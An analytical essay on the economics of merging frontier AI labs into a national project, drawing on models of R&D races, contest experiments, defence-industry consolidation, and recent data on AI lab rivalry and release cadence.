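### When a merger removes duplication

Two recent papers disagree about what a merged firm does with the research teams it inherits. In *A simple model of mergers and innovation*, Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017) found that merging firms always cut their research effort. Other firms increase theirs in response, but total innovation tends to fall. They added that their model casts doubt on using the inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation to judge mergers.

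Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, replied that this proof depends on a merged firm dividing its research budget equally between its teams, which Federico and colleagues had assumed without noticing. The firm might do better to close one team and give the other the whole budget, because if both teams succeed, they have made the same invention twice.

In one of Denicolò and Polo's examples, two rival teams compete for a prize, which they share if both succeed. A team that spends R has a √R chance of success, so spending 1 guarantees success. When the prize is worth 1, a merger lowers the chance that at least one team succeeds from 64% to 56%, because the merged firm cuts both teams' budgets. When the prize is worth 2.5, a merger raises that chance from 95% to 100%, because the merged firm closes one team and spends enough on the other to guarantee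 success.

No budget guarantees success in frontier research. In a race model, one team with a double budget should succeed sooner than two separate teams only if doubling a team's budget more than doubles its arrival rate (its chance of success per unit of time), which is unusual. This never happens with square-root returns. It could happen in AI if each lab alone had too little compute to train the kind of model it wanted, so that a half-sized attempt would almost certainly fail. Once every lab has enough compute for such a run, closing teams to avoid duplication probably delays the first success.

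Denicolò and Polo also say that a merger is more likely to increase innovation when the firms' projects tend to succeed or fail together than when one tends to succeed where the other fails. To judge whether merging AI labs would help, a government would therefore need to know how similar their research programmes are, which outsiders can't easily see.

### Giving up and slowing down

In the race models above, a firm's chance of success doesn't depend on its past work, so no firm is ahead. When progress accumulates, a firm can fall behind and may stop trying. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) describes a race in which firms can see each other's progress and a follower cannot jump past the leader. The follower may drop out even if the lead is small, and the leader can then slow down. If a follower can jump ahead, or if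 firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, both may keep competing.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) studied races in which luck affects every step. It found conditions under which the leader tries harder than the follower and both try harder the closer they are. The example with yearly costs shows the same pattern if a firm needs more than one advance to win.

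| Position | Leader's arrival rate | Follower's arrival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms need one more advance | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The leader needs one, the follower two | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| The leader needs one, the follower three | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| A firm that needs one and has no rival | 0.36 | – |

Once a firm falls one advance behind, the two firms' combined effort drops by about half. When the follower is two advances behind, it has almost given up, and the leader works hardly any faster than a firm with no rival. A merger between a leader and a distant follower would therefore reduce their combined effort only a little, while a merger between level firms would reduce it a lot.

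Frontier labs seem closer to the top row, since they are about level and can overtake each other directly. They can test each other's released models but not the ones still in training, so a lab that looks behind may have a better model on the way, and its rivals can't safely slow down. This would change if one lab made a long run of advances that the others could not copy.

Followers may also take more risks because they are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 participants into pairs, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. The player who had gone further at the end won a large prize. But a winner could lose everything,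 and the chance of this rose with every Unsafe choice, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. They were also more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, which was the clearest pattern in the data. The researchers had not set out to test either effect. They had predicted in advance that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. The effect of position is also fragile, since it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

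The rules of the game may explain some of the effect. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player who expected to lose had little to fear from choosing Unsafe. Players also couldn't drop out or save money by trying less, which is what a follower does in Harris and Vickers' race, so the experiment doesn't show that followers speed up when they can give up. It also provides no evidence about how people behave without an opponent, because every participant had one. If labs do act like the participants, a close race could bring a capability sooner partly because they skip safety work, which would raise the risk of catastrophe.

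### How people behave in contests

Contests between programmers test more directly whether extra rivals reduce effort but improve the best result. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied 9,661 contests, covering 645 problems, on TopCoder, a website where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. The site divided entrants into virtual rooms, and people in different rooms worked on the same problems for up to 75 minutes. The number of people in a room varied largely by chance, because some people who signed up did not take part.

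Average scores were lower in rooms with more people, which Boudreau and colleagues attribute to weaker incentives when each person is less likely to win. The best score in the room fell less, and it was higher on problems that combined several areas of knowledge, where nobody had a standard method. The loss of effort mattered more on routine problems.

The difference between the two kinds of problem could be large. Programmers submitted 264 answers to a simple mathematical puzzle about stacking playing cards, and 82% were correct. Of the 338 people who opened a problem about basketball tactics, which also drew on geometry and graph theory, only 47 produced a working solution. Frontier AI research is more like the basketball problem, so on this evidence it should benefit from more independent attempts.

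However, almost every room had between 15 and 20 people, so the study measures the effect of adding a few people to a large group and can't show what happens when four competitors become one.

The drop in effort may not apply to the best competitors. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, examined 755 software contests that assigned people to rooms at random. Most competitors did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. One explanation, from *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, is that more entrants raise the standard a winner must beat, so an expert who still has a good chance of winning has to try harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are more like these experts than like the average entrant, so extra rivals might not discourage them much.

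Competition can also affect what people try. Gross (2020), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied contests in which designers submit logo ideas to a client for a fixed prize. Tougher competition led designers to produce original ideas instead of adjusting their earlier ones, but very heavy competition led them to stop investing in the contest. Gross (2015), in an early version of the paper, called this pattern an inverted-U. The first effect supports keeping at least one serious rival, since a lab with none might refine its existing models for longer before trying something new. The second is probably less relevant to AI, because a designer who gives up on one logo can enter another contest the next day, while a frontier lab has already spent billions of dollars on AI development.

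Software and logo contests have fixed or short deadlines, so they show how good the results are but provide little evidence about timing. Structural biology provides evidence on both, because researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, with the date and objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used a protein's known features to predict how many citations its structure would attract, and compared structures near the top of the predicted range with those near the bottom.

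Important structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race between teams. Researchers finished them about two and a half months sooner, out of a typical 21 or 22 months, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also compared these researchers with publicly funded consortia that care less about publishing first. If difficulty affects both groups in the same way, competition made researchers finish over four months sooner, about 20% faster, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein also surveyed scientists from several fields, and those told to imagine more competition said they would work faster and do fewer checks.

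These savings cover only the time between collecting the data and depositing the structure, not the earlier work of getting a protein to form crystals. Racing can also lower the quality of the structure. A rough structure is often enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug usually takes a better one. Other researchers later made up most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the experiment, so the race may have saved no time for someone who needed the better structure. Hill and Stein estimate that this later work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

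Even without the pressure to be first, the public consortia deposited their structures on average more than a year sooner after collecting the data than other researchers did. They were faster at every level of importance, though by less for the most important structures. Their structures were somewhat simpler, and they published a paper about only 19% of them, compared with 83% for other researchers, who normally waited to deposit a structure until they had a draft paper ready. The consortia's mission was to make structures available, and not writing papers probably saved them more time than racing saved the others.

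## What would drive a project with no domestic rival

A state project would have no profits to protect, so the replacement effect would not slow it down. This advantage is limited, because in the worked example of Reinganum's model most of a monopolist's delay comes from having no rival.

An owner with no rival could still hurry if it wanted the result badly enough. In that example, one owner running both teams would match the pace of two rival firms only if it valued the advance about five and a half times as highly as each of them did. A government might value it that highly if it agreed with Situational Awareness that AI will be "an utterly decisive military technology".

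### China as the rival

Fear of China is the most obvious substitute for domestic competition. Aschenbrenner expects alarm about a Chinese AI programme, or about Chinese spies in American labs, to persuade Washington to start a project. American officials already talk this way. Gibbons notes that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

Fear of losing to China would push the project hardest when the two countries are close. Forethought points out that a bigger lead leaves less reason to race, and in the earlier example of a race with several steps, a leader two advances ahead worked hardly any faster than a firm with no rival. Pooling the American labs' compute should widen the lead over China, at least at first, so a successful merger would weaken the project's main reason to hurry.

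The gap must also be visible. Anyone can test the models that Chinese developers release openly, but if China moved its best work into a secret project, American officials would have to guess the size of the gap. They might assume the worst and hurry, or assume that China was far behind and relax, regardless of what China was actually doing.

A project can also outlast the fear that started it. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued at full speed while the war with Japan went on. Forethought similarly suggests that a project created to beat China might find it politically hard to slow down, even with a large lead.

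### Careers and a sense of mission

Officials who earn no share of a profit may still work hard to impress whoever decides on their next job. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The economics of career concerns, part II*, modelled this motive in government agencies and found that it weakens when an agency pursues several missions, and weakens further when outsiders are unsure which missions it is pursuing. A delay reflects badly on the director of a project with one clear goal, but if the project has four goals, outsiders can't easily tell whether the director did poorly or was busy with the other three.

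The Manhattan Project had one overriding goal, but an AI project would probably have to be the first to reach a capability, prevent a catastrophe, keep secrets from China and share the benefits with the public. Secrecy would hide researchers' good work from people whose opinions matter for their careers. Someone who does well at OpenAI today can get an offer from Anthropic or Google, but a merger would remove most of the other employers a researcher might want to impress.

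Dewatripont and colleagues also found that specialised jobs strengthen officials' incentives and that professional standards can give an agency a sense of mission. An AI project could therefore have separate heads for capabilities, safety and security. A sense of mission can also make people work faster without a race. For example, the public consortia in structural biology deposited their protein structures sooner than scientists who were competing to publish. Their progress was easy to measure, though, because anyone could count the structures.

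### How large the budget could be

A government could make up for weaker incentives by spending more. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an estimate for Epoch AI, starts from earlier national projects. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of American GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo programme reached 0.8%, or about $244 billion, roughly six times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

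Berg and Ho calculate that if the country spent at the Apollo rate for three years and put its AI chips under one organisation, it could carry out a training run by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, around two years ahead of the trend. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but they think a government could obtain it by giving the project priority over other customers.

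Most of this money would go to chips that companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho projected that, on existing trends, AI hardware in the United States would cost about $230 billion a year, almost the same as the Apollo budget. Much of the gain would come from pooling the chips, which they estimate would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

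Their July 2025 estimate assumed ample money and political support. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, that very large purchases could raise prices, and that labs need time for a series of test runs before a much bigger run. Political support may not last. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing.

### Why failing work keeps its funding

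*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) uses a simple model to explain a weakness of large budgets that come from a single source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research programme costs $10 billion a year. A good programme finishes in one year. A poor one takes two, so it costs $20 billion for a result worth only $13 billion, and nobody should start it.

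The funder cannot tell whether a programme is good or poor until the first year is over. By then the first $10 billion has been spent, and another $10 billion will produce a result worth $13 billion, so the funder pays. Managers with poor programmes expect this, so they ask for the initial funding.

If the first funder has no money left and must bring in a second, it has to promise the second funder part of the result, which gives it less reason to supervise the work closely. The result of a poor programme might then be worth only $9 billion. Nobody will pay $10 billion for that, so the programme ends. If cancellation would leave managers worse off than never starting, they will not propose poor programmes.

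Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the difference is even greater if the single funder cares about the benefit to society instead of profit. A government that counts the jobs and reputations of a project's staff has more reason to keep a poor project going.

The same discipline can end good but slow projects. In the model, when funders are small, even capable managers choose quick projects with moderate returns because they doubt that anyone will fund the later stages of a better one. Large funders can support long projects, which may leave everyone better off. A state project would therefore have an advantage if a capability took many years to develop and there was little to show along the way. So far, though, AI labs have been able to show investors a better model every few months.

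A single funder can try to avoid poor projects by screening them in advance. Qian and Xu (1992), in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, argue that such screening rejects promising ideas and delays the rest, because nobody can know early which ones will work. They also find that a centralised economy may start fewer parallel projects, particularly when the projects are small and likely to fail. Their example is the computer industries of centrally planned economies. If Qian and Xu are right, a single owner will often run fewer independent teams than rival firms do, even though it could run as many.

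Private labs could have the same problem if their investors expected a rescue. Schneier and Sanders propose that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. That plan might make poor work at those labs harder to stop.

### What overseers lose without a comparison

If the project were a year late and its director blamed the difficulty of the task, a rival that had finished on time would give overseers good reason to doubt that excuse. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that "competition per se is worthless" after showing that competition between people who work for the same employer is useful only for the information it provides.

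How much overseers can learn from a rival depends on what the teams have in common. Suppose two things besides management quality affect a project's finishing date: the difficulty of the task, which is the same for every team, and each team's own luck. One of these typically shifts the date by 12 months and the other by six. The table shows the typical error when overseers estimate how much of a delay was the managers' fault, assuming the overseers know how well the other teams are run.

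| Other teams to compare with | Error if difficulty matters more | Error if luck matters more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 months | 13.4 months |
| One | 8.0 months | 13.1 months |
| Three | 6.9 months | 12.8 months |

Comparing a project with one similar team removes most of the error in judging it that comparing it with three would remove. The comparison helps a lot only when the difficulty of the work, which the teams share, affects results more than luck does. This is probably true of frontier labs, since they use similar chips and methods. If so, overseers with only one project to look at would judge it much less accurately.

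Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz added in 1983 that rewards based on relative results adjust automatically to a task's difficulty. If every team finds the task hard, a slow one can still win. A single project would have no rival to be compared with, so its overseers would have to set a deadline for something nobody had built before.

Comparison can motivate organisations even when they do not compete for customers. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed that regulators pay each local monopoly according to the costs of similar monopolies elsewhere. A firm's own costs then do not affect its price, so it keeps whatever it saves. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays hospitals in a similar way. *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (Sobel, 1999) argues that this scheme may discourage the investment needed to operate efficiently, and that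 a regulator may do better with less information. The objection about investment is serious for AI research, where most of the work is investment.

Overseers of a single project could still test its models against Chinese and open-weight ones, or compare its progress with the rival labs' pace before the merger. The second comparison would become less useful every year.

### What happened when defence companies merged

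The Pentagon has some experience of buying from fewer suppliers. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, invited defence executives to a dinner, later called "the last supper", and urged them to merge their companies because budgets were about to fall. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes the usual account, in which the mergers that followed left five enormous companies, reduced competition and stifled innovation.

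Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, report that the five largest contractors' share of defence contract spending rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000. They compared markets that mergers between contractors affected a lot with markets that were less affected. They estimate that a merger between two firms that each had 10% of a market would raise the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by seven percentage points. It would also raise the share spent through cost-plus contracts, which give a supplier little reason to cut costs, by five points.

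Yet Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in what the government paid. They think the government's power as the main or only buyer kept prices down. Suppliers that hope to sell to the Pentagon for decades have a reason not to overcharge it now.

*Pentagon Acknowledges Problem of Contractor Mergers*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes a worse example: United Launch Alliance, a joint venture that gave Lockheed Martin and Boeing a monopoly on launching military satellites. The programme fell behind schedule and its cost more than doubled, and POGO says the Pentagon had to accept this because it had no other supplier. One programme is weaker evidence than a comparison across many markets, but this one is closer to a single AI project, because most of the markets that Carril and Duggan studied still had more than one supplier.

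More competition does not always improve results. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) argue that the Pentagon should weigh lower contract prices against the risk that the winning contractor does the work badly. The evidence on costs also does not establish how quickly suppliers developed new technology.

### Rival teams under one owner

The United States has run competing laboratories inside a national programme before. In September 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, in Livermore, California, after the physicist Edward Teller complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device two months later, too soon for the new laboratory's work to have made much difference. Livermore's first tests failed, but the laboratory later designed a small warhead for the navy's Polaris missiles.

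Los Alamos and Livermore competed even though the University of California managed both, so teams can compete under the same manager. But the government kept Livermore open after its early failures, and both laboratories still exist. They competed more for prestige and assignments than for survival.

In *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, Bhattacharya (2021) studied how many competitors a government should pay for. The paper examines contests in which the US Navy asks small companies to develop products it wants. In the first stage, companies receive about $80,000 each to test whether an idea is feasible. Some then get a larger contract to build a prototype, and at most one gets a contract to deliver the product. Bhattacharya's preliminary slides from 2017 show that three quarters of the contests had two or three entrants and only about 9% led to a delivery contract.

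A model fitted to these data estimates that letting more companies into the later stages would raise the total surplus (the value of the product minus all research and delivery costs) by 25%, according to a summary in Microeconomic Insights. The Defense Department's share would be largest with about half the current competition, because it pays for all the research but gets only about half the gain. A government that owned the teams would keep all the gain, so it would have less reason to limit their number, unless officials cared mainly about staying within budget.

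Bhattacharya's online appendix separates the benefit of extra attempts from the effect of changes in how hard companies try. For contests in which the Navy invited four companies, it compares having one contestant with having four that all reach the second stage. The surplus is about 265% higher with four. Extra attempts alone would raise it by 283%, but changes in effort reduce that gain by 18 percentage points.

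This is encouraging for a single project, since an owner can pay for extra attempts even if its teams feel no rivalry. But effort mattered little partly because success was rare, so a company seldom had to worry that a competitor would also succeed. Frontier labs succeed much more often, so the extra attempt from another lab would add less, while its presence might have more effect on how hard the others work. The Navy's contests were also tiny compared with frontier AI development, and the results concern value for money, not speed.

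Sharing results between teams is one of the main attractions of a single owner. In the published estimates, making companies share their first-stage breakthroughs raises the surplus by 47%. In the preliminary slides, however, when two contestants had both reached the second stage, sharing cut the surplus from $54,000 per contest to $4,000, because each could wait for the other's breakthrough. Adding a prize for successful first-stage work raised it to $93,000. Teams that must share everything may therefore need a reward for the breakthroughs they make.

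### Whether the teams would believe in the contest

A single owner can promise a prize to the winning team but, once one team has succeeded, may prefer to avoid conflict by dividing the credit, compute and promotions equally. The table adds this uncertainty to the earlier race with yearly costs, in which two teams compete for a total prize of 100. The teams expect the owner either to give the winner everything or to split the prize equally.

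| Chance that the winner gets everything | Arrival rate per team | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 9 months |
| 80% | 0.57 | 10 months |
| 50% | 0.39 | 15 months |
| 0% | 0.15 | 39 months |

If two teams are certain that the owner will split the prize between them, they take longer than the 33 months one team takes alone, because each can do little and still collect half of whatever the other achieves. But if they think there is an even chance of a split, they take less than half as long as one team.

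The owner may also end the contest early. Once one team pulls ahead, the other looks like a waste of money, and closing it saves its budget immediately. Teams that expect this may favor results that will look impressive at the next review over slower work that matters more. Separate companies do not depend on an owner's promise, because customers reward the winner. Forethought makes a similar point about markets inside a central project, which the project could easily abandon because they would exist as a matter of policy rather than competitive survival.

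Congress could make the promise more believable by giving each team its own multi-year budget in law. The government could also offer the winner a large later contract. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, found that companies' gains from government research were linked to later production contracts, but only when large or vertically integrated firms had won the research award without competition. This suggests that later work can be a valuable reward, but it is weaker support for using that work as the prize in an open contest.

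### One base model, several companies

In the hybrid that Forethought describes, a central project would train the general base model without a domestic rival, and several companies would compete to build finished products from it.

Letting several companies build on one national base model would preserve most of the gain from pooling compute for the largest training runs. It would also let outsiders try many uses of the technology, as inventors did after the break-up of the Bell System gave them access to its customers. If one company got far more out of the base model than the others, overseers would learn that the others could do better.

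They would learn much less about the central project, because every company would start from the same base model. If that model was mediocre, all the products would suffer, and no domestic competitor could show that a better one had been possible. The companies would complain, but they could not switch unless the government let them use foreign or open-weight models. The project would also have no commercial reason to release its best models quickly, so the companies would need a rule that forced it to.

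The government could fund a second base-model team to provide a comparison. Under Greenblatt's formula, splitting the staff and compute evenly would not slow progress if the two teams shared every advance and did not duplicate work. In practice, the split would slow progress somewhat, especially on the biggest training runs, since each team would have only half the chips.

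## What rivalry among AI labs has done so far

Competition between AI labs could bring forward model releases, speed up the underlying research, or attract more investment. A lab often has a capability for weeks or months before selling it, so it can respond to a rival by releasing something it has already built, without speeding up its research.

### Google's code red, December 2022

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, most people in the field thought Google led the world in AI research. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern large language models, but the company had not released a chatbot to the public. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared an internal "code red" because ChatGPT might threaten Google's search business, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

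Google's caution looks like the replacement effect, since people who ask a chatbot make fewer of the searches that earn Google advertising money. Pichai gave another reason in 2025, saying that the chatbot "still had a lot of issues at that time" and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later "in a different world". A chief executive would find this reason easier to admit, but both could be true.

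If Pichai is right, ChatGPT brought Google's chatbot forward by months, not years. Google's hurried products also had embarrassing faults. Its first Gemini models produced historically inaccurate pictures, and its AI search summaries included advice to eat glue. Hill and Stein found a similar pattern in structural biology, where competing teams finished protein structures sooner but less well.

ChatGPT probably had a larger effect on what Google chose to work on, which a launch date doesn't measure. Google started racing to catch up almost immediately, and Goldman describes the release of Gemini 3 three years later as Google's comeback.

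### OpenAI's code red, December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On 1 December Sam Altman declared a code red in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He moved people and compute to improving ChatGPT and delayed several other projects, including advertising. He also promised a new model the following week and said it had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, four weeks after GPT-5.1.

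Google's release probably does not explain why OpenAI had a better model within a month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason the model came out that week. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports her comments and adds that outside companies had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI had finished the model before Altman wrote his memo. OpenAI had a motive to deny that it was panicking, but the ten days between the memo and the release were too few to build a frontier model.

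The code red therefore affected the launch more than the research. It may have moved the date a little or improved the product. OpenAI also delayed other work to do this, so anyone looking only at ChatGPT would overstate how much the whole company sped up. But OpenAI had faced strong competitors the whole time it was building GPT-5.2, and that steadier pressure could have sped up the research even though the release dates wouldn't show it.

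### How long a model stays on top

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024. No later model has led for even a third as long as GPT-4. The lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

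The scores in Epoch AI's data give this sequence of leaders from August 2025 to the following June.

| Model | Lab | Release | Score | Days on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
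| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | Still top in mid-June |

Only two of these six changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other four, OpenAI replaced its own model, so rivals overtook the leader less often than every seven weeks. OpenAI may still have replaced its models quickly because rivals were close behind. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, scored only 0.3 points lower, well within the margin of error.

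Ordinary users see even smaller differences. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic held the top five places in early July 2026, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. By late November, the site listed Google in all of the top three places, Meta in fourth and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 in seventh. Yet only 16 points separated first from fourth, so users would prefer the top model to the fourth about 52% of the time.

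Customers switch models quickly, which gives labs a commercial reason to release often. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) cites figures from Vercel, a web application hosting company, that put a model's half-life at six weeks. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, who can change models more easily than a bank or a hospital can. But Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* found that IT teams at larger companies were also avoiding long commitments so they could switch suppliers. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant lab was the bigger worry. Such a lab could slow AI's spread through the economy, regardless of its effect on the pace of research.

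### More releases without faster progress

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 major releases by seven American and Chinese labs between March 2023 and July 2026.

| Average days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven labs together | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic alone | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI alone | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |

The top row exaggerates the change because the number of competing labs grew. The rows for single labs avoid that problem, but they still reflect a switch from saving improvements for one big annual model to selling smaller updates. Segreto points out that a lab can make that switch only once. The count also has gaps. It lists no frontier language model from Meta after April 2025, although Epoch AI's data include one from April 2026.

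Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) The rise should have sped up if more frequent releases meant faster progress. A lab that improves at that rate adds 4.4 points per release if it releases a model every 116 days and 1.1 points if it releases one every 29 days, so customers get the same progress in smaller steps.

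Smaller, more frequent releases get improvements out a little sooner. If improvements come steadily, the average one waits 58 days for the next release under the slower schedule and about 15 days under the faster one. This one-time gain of about six weeks doesn't make the next improvement come any sooner, unless rivals or the lab's own researchers learn something from the early release.

### How rivals learn from one another

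Google published its transformer paper in 2017, and OpenAI built the GPT models on the idea. That work and DeepMind's work on protein structures both came before Google had to defend its main business against another AI company, so important AI research evidently does not require fierce commercial rivalry. Rivalry may even discourage publication, because a lab that publishes now helps competitors who can take its customers within weeks. When reporters asked how OpenAI had improved GPT-5.2, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, declined to describe the training methods.

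A lab can learn from a rival's result even without knowing the method behind it. By late 2025, some researchers believed that labs had little left to gain from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Google's researchers then said that better pretraining had helped Gemini 3, which gave other labs a reason to look for further gains there.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Dozens of leading OpenAI researchers left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. OpenAI lost these researchers while it was competing with other labs, but the field gained another company with its own research programme. In a single national project, colleagues could share what they knew without changing jobs. But a researcher whose idea was rejected by managers would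 have nowhere else in the country to try it with comparable compute.

Followers have caught up quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and six and a half months later Google took the top score with its own reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to its *Data Insights*.

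Followers catch up partly through their own research and partly by copying, and how they spend their compute could help to separate the two. A follower that already knows which ideas worked should need fewer experiments, so its final training runs should take up a larger share of its research compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax fitted the prediction and Z.ai did not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

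### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Google owned two leading AI labs, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, which had each built large language models. In April 2023, four months after the code red, Pichai merged them into Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, and said this would speed up Google's progress.

The merged lab released its first Gemini model in December 2023, about eight months after the merger, to a poor reception. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top score on Epoch AI's index almost two years after the merger. The merger therefore did not put Google ahead quickly, though Google might have taken even longer if the two labs had stayed separate. Google was also hiring and buying far more chips during those years, so nobody can say how much of its recovery came from the merger.

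Google had an easier job merging Google Brain and DeepMind than a national project would have merging rival labs. Both labs already had the same owner, so Google did not need to settle ownership or persuade shareholders to sell. It also had OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up with. The merger is some evidence that combining labs can work while strong rivals remain outside, but it doesn't show how a merged lab would behave without them.

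Google's earlier years may be more relevant to a project with rival teams inside it. From 2014 to 2022, Google owned two strong AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, and faced less commercial pressure than it does now. The labs produced much of the research modern AI depends on, and OpenAI turned it into ChatGPT, the product that started the race. This is only one case, but it suggests that a project without outside rivals might do better at research than at getting the results to the public.

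### Capital and compute

The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that it would reach about $770 billion in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry still couldn't buy enough compute to meet demand.

Anthropic shows how much money a single challenger can attract. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised, $131 billion of it still unspent, and roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure for the company's plans, but either would have been hard to imagine for a company of its size three years earlier. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of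 debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

Rivalry explains part of this investment. Investors would not have put $141 billion into a second lab if OpenAI's lead had looked permanent, and OpenAI had to keep raising money partly because Google was catching up. But the combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August, according to Epoch AI. Investors would have wanted a share of a market growing that fast even if one company had supplied all of it. They might have wanted it more, since that company could have charged higher prices.

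Competition can also hold spending back. Axios reported that investors had become less keen on OpenAI's shares because it had spent heavily on compute while Anthropic had been more careful. Investors couldn't have made that comparison if there had been only one company. Their reluctance might have prevented waste, or it might have slowed the building of data centres that OpenAI would soon have needed.

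When chips are scarce, extra money at first raises their price and moves them from one buyer to another, and only later leads to more factories and power stations. The leading labs have been winning the competition for chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In the podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel says he expects the two labs to outbid nearly everyone else because they earn more from each chip.

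If that forecast is right, some compute will be pooled through the market without a merger. Merging five equal labs gives one project five times the compute of each, but merging two equal labs that have already outbid the others only doubles it. The gain from a national project would therefore shrink as the leading labs grew, and a merger of the two leaders would remove the last close competitor.

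### Research or customers

A lab that competes for customers must also use compute to serve them. Epoch AI has estimates for the three companies with the best data.

| Company and period | Compute for research | Compute for customers | Research as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
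| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

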